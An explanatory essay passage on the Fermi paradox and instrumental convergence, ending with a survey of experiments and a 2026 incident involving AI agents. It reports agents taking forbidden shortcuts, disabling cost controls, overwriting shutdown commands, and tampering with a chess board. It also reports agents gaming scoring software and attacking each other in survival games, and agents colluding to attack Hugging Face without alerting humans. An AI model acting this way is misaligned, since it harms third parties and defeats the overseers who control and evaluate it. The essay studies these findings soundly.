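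This is strong evidence against minds like the pi calculator, which would want all the energy it could get, at least in galaxies where such a mind had had time to spread. It is much weaker evidence against other minds, because a civilisation that had settled every star in its galaxy and took a tenth of the light would have gone unnoticed.

Other searches look for Dyson spheres around individual stars. Project Hephaistos, led by astronomers at Uppsala University, has set upper limits on how common partial spheres could be in our galaxy. The tightest limit is about one in 100,000 objects, according to the second *Project Hephaistos* paper (Suazo et al., 2024). In a galaxy of 200 billion stars, that would still allow up to two million spheres.

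The same team then searched about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years and picked out seven M dwarfs as candidates. Each seemed to give off too much infrared light, as it would if a structure around it were absorbing about 7 to 17 per cent of its output. In the third paper of the series, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) studied these and three similar stars more closely. They found ordinary M dwarfs and could not explain the extra infrared. None of the stars showed the usual signs of youth, which would have suggested a disc of dust left over from the star's formation.

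In the fourth paper, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) explained two of the seven using James Webb Space Telescope observations from July and September 2025. They found a distant galaxy almost directly behind each star. One galaxy appears to contain a quasar surrounded by hot dust, and the other is forming stars rapidly. The older infrared telescope, WISE, couldn't separate the galaxies from the stars because they are about one arcsecond apart, and WISE blurred together everything within 6 to 12 arcseconds.

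The other five probably have similar explanations. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate by the astronomer Andrew Blain that dusty galaxies of the first kind are common enough for chance alignments to explain all seven candidates. Zackrisson and colleagues add that other astronomers have detected radio emission close to several candidates. M dwarfs rarely emit steady radio waves that strong, so the emission suggests an active galaxy in the background.

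A single Dyson sphere would not be evidence of expansion to other stars, since a civilization that never left its own system could build one around its sun. Searches for Dyson spheres therefore test whether advanced minds want a great deal of energy. They have found no confirmed case so far, but this rules out only the possibility that such structures are fairly common in the galaxy.

### Common but unseen

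Several explanations allow aliens to be common but unseen. Sandberg and colleagues object, much as Hart did, that such explanations have to hold for almost every civilisation. Explanations based on sustainable growth or on waiting for a colder universe have to meet the same requirement.

According to the zoo hypothesis, aliens know about the Earth and deliberately leave it alone. In its usual form, advanced civilisations share a strong ethical code against interfering with primitive life. This seems to require every civilisation within reach to agree, since one that broke the code could reveal them all. But if a single civilisation controlled the region around the Sun and could keep the others out, its wishes alone would be enough.

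The physicist Gato-Rivera (2006) similarly suggests in *The Fermi Paradox in the light of the Inflationary and Brane World Cosmologies* that advanced civilisations have already settled most large galaxies, and that humans live inside one of these civilisations without knowing it. Her proposal doesn't need a universal code, only hosts who are not aggressive. She thinks the lack of any alien attack in recorded history could be a clue that humans have such hosts. It is a weak clue, because there would also have been no attack if Earth had no alien neighbours.

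To explain why astronomers see nothing further away, Gato-Rivera adds that all sufficiently advanced civilisations camouflage their planets for fear of aggressive ones. This explanation does need a motive that nearly every mind shares. Fear of attack is more likely to be shared than an ethical code, because staying alive helps with most goals. But a civilisation strong enough to fear nobody would have no reason to hide, and large amounts of waste heat would be hard to conceal.

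If the zoo hypothesis is true, it is evidence for expansion. The aliens watching us must have spread at least as far as the Sun, or sent machines that did, and explored enough to find the Earth. But they don't want to communicate with us or take everything they reach.

Another suggestion is that aliens find humans too dull to contact. Gato-Rivera quotes the astronomer Robert Jastrow, who thought that civilisations billions of years ahead of us would see humans as larvae, and asked who would want to communicate with larvae. But some humans spend their careers studying larvae, and one alien civilisation with similar interests would be enough for contact. Indifference is also a poor explanation for the lack of visible engineering. People who take no interest in ants still build roads where ants can see them. Aliens who expanded without caring about us would have little reason to hide their work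 or to leave the asteroids alone.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that artificial minds could spread without being noticed. The lack of civilisations that use a whole galaxy's energy suggests that conspicuous expansion is rare or absent, but it doesn't rule out machines that spread thinly and use little power at each star. On this view, astronomers should search harder for alien artefacts and faint traces of technology.

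Whether this explanation is plausible depends on the minds' goals. The scholar could learn a great deal from small observatories scattered among the stars, and the homebody might want only a few distant lookouts, but the pi calculator would never leave most of a star's light unused. The explanation doesn't require the minds to share a final goal. It does require every expander within range to be content with little energy or face some obstacle to using more, because even one pi calculator among the faint machines would keep the galaxy from looking empty.

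### If AI destroys its makers

In 2024 the astronomer Michael Garrett suggested that AI might explain the silence by destroying civilisations before they could spread. Even if AI does destroy its makers, that may not explain the silence, because the AI could survive and expand, and astronomers could see its work as easily as theirs.

Suppose that 1,000 civilisations arose in the galaxy, that AI destroyed 900 of them, and that 1 per cent of those AIs then expanded. There would be nine expanding AIs, even if none of the other 100 civilisations expanded. The nine would be accidents of the kind Olson describes.

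In De Visscher's simulations, the silence is more surprising if intelligent machines long outlive the species that build them. He treats building an advanced AI as an extra filter that many species fail to pass, but allows that the machines may outlast their makers. When he raised the machines' median lifetime from a million years to 100 million, and left that of biological civilisations at 1,000 years, the chance that the galaxy contained no detectable intelligence fell from 36 to about 22 per cent.

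For AI to explain the silence, nearly all the machines that outlive their makers would have to stay at home or remain hidden. That would be surprising, because more energy would serve so many goals. Or the machines might usually perish too, in which case the sky would be silent whatever they had wanted. An AI that helped to start a war, for example, might not survive the loss of the power stations and factories that kept it running.

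## What present AI systems do when these behaviours would help them

Researchers can't experiment on an alien civilisation, but they can give a language model a goal and see what else it does. The results reveal little about minds in general, because language models cover a tiny part of the range of possible minds. They learn from human writing, and developers then train them to do jobs that people want done. A model that resists being shut down may be copying what people write about survival, and one that shuts down on request may do so only because its developers trained it to.

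The experiments can still test part of Omohundro's and Bostrom's argument. If resources, safety and information help with nearly every goal, a capable system with an unrelated goal should sometimes seek them without being told to. Most experiments use agents, which in this field usually means language models connected to software that lets them act, for example by running commands on a computer.

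### Able to copy itself, or trying to

A self-replicating probe would need both the ability to copy itself and a reason to do so. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) claims the first evidence that AI systems can carry out the whole process of copying themselves. Earlier evaluations had found them too weak in planning, creativity and persistence for some of the steps. But copying was the assigned task in the 2025 test, so success does not show that a system would copy itself unasked.

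*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a test of whether an AI agent will choose to copy itself when its instructions never mention copying. The agent runs a service on a group of computers, and the experimenters watch whether it replicates when demand stays high or resources run short. A positive result would be hard to interpret, because engineers routinely start extra copies of a program when demand rises, and an agent that did the same might only be doing its job.

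*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) reports that agents in a simulated world reproduced without being asked to. The agents lived on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used two units of energy, standing still used one, and creating an offspring used 150. Food supplied 50 units, and an agent that ran out of energy died. Over 200 steps with plenty of food, the population grew exponentially and few agents died. Masumori and Ikegami ran this version with only GPT-4o-mini because the growing population made it too expensive to repeat.

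They suggest that models pick up survival habits from human text. That seems more likely than instrumental convergence, because these agents had no further goal for their offspring to serve. The prompt also listed reproduction among the few available actions, so an agent with energy to spare had little else to try.

### Shortcuts at work

An office job offers a more realistic test, because the agent has a goal and a rule against the easiest way of reaching it. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) presents seven such jobs. In one, a cloud service is about to run short of money, and the agent can either scale the service down and request an extension or take credits from another team without approval. In another, the agent has to save the results of a long computation before a cost control stops it, but could disable the control instead.

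Ten models each did every job in eight versions, three times per version, for a total of 1,680 runs. Software checked what had changed on the computer, so the score did not depend on how a model described its reasons. Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of these cases, taking the shortcut in about 17 per cent of their runs, compared with about 2 per cent for the other eight models. Some cases may not have been disobedience, since two of the eight versions permitted the shortcut.

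Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, or about 33 more cases in 210 runs, while stressing that success was critical made no comparable difference. The agents thus became much more willing to use forbidden means when they could not finish the task otherwise. This is instrumental behaviour, but it falls well short of Omohundro's prediction that systems would gather resources early because they might be useful for almost anything. These agents took what they needed for one task. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that they classified the agents' actions, not their causes, and that the shortcuts need not result from any strategy against human interests.

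A closer test of Omohundro's prediction is whether an agent takes more than its job requires. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and gave them 2,800 maintenance tasks, in runs of ten. A model that had to tighten the rules for remote logins, for example, might also give itself permanent access. In some runs, the researchers threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of its tests.

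Other language models judged the records and tended to be too strict, so Azarm and colleagues corrected the results using human judgements. The corrected rates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 per cent across models. The judges caught every case when the researchers explicitly prompted models to seek power, so the low rates are probably not due to judges failing to recognise it. Models gamed the tests and resisted changes to a goal more often than they sought power. Omohundro's argument predicts this resistance to goal changes.

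This near-null result is good evidence that current models seldom grab power during ordinary work, but weaker evidence about what they would do with more to gain. Each task allowed at most 25 turns, and permanent access to a computer is worth little to an agent that will soon finish using it. The models may also have behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. Azarm and colleagues looked for signs of this in the models' written reasoning, but a model might suspect a test without writing that down.

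### Playing the part that a prompt suggests

Reports of models that resist being switched off have attracted far more attention than these low rates. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which models working through maths problems were asked to shut down. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly told not to. This resembles a robot that protects itself to finish its work. But Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis that found ambiguous instructions and sensitivity to wording could explain much of this behaviour. A model told both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown may simply prioritise finishing the problems.

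The same review mentions a real counterpart to Omohundro's chess robot. Agents playing against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, occasionally altered the board in their own favour. They did so especially when the experimenters had told them they could not win by normal play, which again left them no honest way to succeed.

Masumori and Ikegami ran a harsher survival test, placing two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83 per cent of trials and two Gemini models did in half, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests only about six trials per model.

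When the researchers added one sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami think GPT-4o's change suggests that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. It seems at least as plausible that GPT-4o was playing whichever role the prompt suggested, since one sentence was enough to make it mostly peaceful. The researchers had told the agents that they could "attack and kill" and asked them to describe their thoughts and feelings, which makes a drama about starvation a natural thing to write. An attack also gained very little, since the victim's energy could sustain the attacker for at most 20 more steps.

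In another test, the agents were told to fetch treasure, and the only path to it led through lethal poison. Four models, including GPT-4o, obeyed in only a third of trials, although three of the four had always obeyed when the path was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time but advanced only about seven squares on average, roughly half as far as on the safe path, presumably because the poison killed them. The agents that held back may have been keeping themselves alive in case another route appeared, as the instrumental argument predicts, or they may have avoided the poison because people in stories do.

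### Agents left to themselves

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) gave six models a memory store and a way to message a human operator, and told them to do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles, and began each new cycle from its closing notes on the previous one. The agents set themselves projects in seven of the 18 runs, ran experiments on their own thinking in four, and philosophised about their own nature in seven. GPT-5 and o3 chose projects every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 always chose philosophy.

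None of the agents asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond its session. This null result for expansion is limited, because the agents could do almost nothing outside their memory store, ten cycles is a short time, and an agent with no goal has no use for resources. Some of the agents did soon have goals of their own, though. One o3 agent spent its run inventing an algorithm based on ant trails and wrote a program to test it. It could not run the program and never asked for a computer that could, although one would have been very useful to it.

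The agents explored ideas freely, but Szeider's prompt had described them as designed for "continuous exploration". They varied widely in how often they contacted the operator, with Claude Sonnet 4 averaging 8.3 messages per run and o3 averaging 0.7. Szeider thinks these patterns probably reflect training data and model design, not self-awareness.

Researchers have also left models to talk to copies of themselves. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes these conversations drifting into a "spiritual bliss" state. According to Nautilus, the copies moved from discussing consciousness to profuse gratitude and then to spiritual themes, emoji and silence, although nobody had intentionally trained them to. When models could end the conversation, they usually left after about seven turns, before the spiritual stage, so they seem to have had no strong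 wish to keep talking.

*Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises a later repeat with seven models, each with 200 conversations of 30 turns. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Sonnet 4, at about 72 per cent, and for Opus 4, at about 35 per cent. Newer models favoured other topics, with Claude Mythos Preview talking mostly about uncertainty and Haiku 4.5 about the conversation itself. If minds naturally converged on one subject, we would not expect that subject to change between models from the same company.

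Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares the bliss conversations to an AI copying a picture, then copying the copy, and so on until the result is a caricature. A slight leaning can grow this way without any aim behind it. If every reply made a theme 10 per cent stronger, 30 replies would make it about 17 times as strong. These conversations are also poor evidence about communication between separate minds, because researchers brought the speakers together and two copies of one model do not have separate origins.

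### How much they look around

Masumori and Ikegami's simulated world gives some evidence about exploration. When single agents searched for food, all the models made more long journeys than an agent moving at random would. Once food was plentiful, the models behaved differently despite having the same instructions. GPT-4.1-mini agents settled near the food after they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, while GPT-4o agents kept roaming even though they no longer needed to.

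Bandit problems, in which a player chooses between a familiar lever and an uncertain one, allow a more exact comparison with people. *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) uses data from 45 people who played a two-lever version. Each language model played that version 300 times under each style of prompting, and played a harder version, with four levers whose payouts change, 15 times. Some models answered directly and others reasoned step by step. But the goal in a bandit problem is to raise a score, so even perfect play would show only that a model explores when exploring serves the task.

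### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These numbers come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and sent investigators to OpenAI to study the agents' messages and reasoning.

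The designers of the test estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the software that would score them. METR judges that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scoring worked. Its investigators used AI to sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

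| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scoring software or reach it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To gain shared computing resources or access | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the program it was supposed to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

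The investigators had no time to check this sorting carefully, and they could not run new experiments on the model behind most of the attack. But the table fits the instrumental argument quite well. An agent that cannot pass by honest means has a strong reason to learn how its examiner works, and may want more computing resources to do so. Blocking the honest route also had the largest effect in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' experiment. Far more agents went along in the attack than in that experiment. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours beforehand joined the attack. They had days to work and could see others breaking the rules. They were also a selected group, since most of the tens of thousands of agents never found the others.

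Role-play is a less convincing explanation here than in the simulated world. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and METR found none that concluded it was an intended part of the test. Misplaced obedience may explain more of the behaviour. METR notes that agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. An OpenAI researcher also said the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, though METR did not investigate whether this had caused the behaviour.

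The way the agents cooperated gives some support to that explanation. They usually shared discoveries that had no clear benefit for their own tasks, and METR noticed no free-riding. Some risked failing their own task, or crashing permanently, so that the others could learn from the result. An agent that wanted only to complete its own task would have had little reason to do this, and one with a simple drive for self-preservation would be expected to avoid it. The generosity could come from training to work in teams, or from a habit of helpfulness that the agents extended to one another.

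An agent started the main exchange of messages to ask for ideas about a task that it had concluded was impossible. Others reacted with great excitement when they found that they were not alone, but about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model, so this was hardly contact between minds of separate origin. The agents showed much less interest in talking to people. In about 1,300 records, METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human to what was happening, and none of them did. Fear of being caught was probably not the main reason, since the agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people. Some decided that reporting the problem was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.
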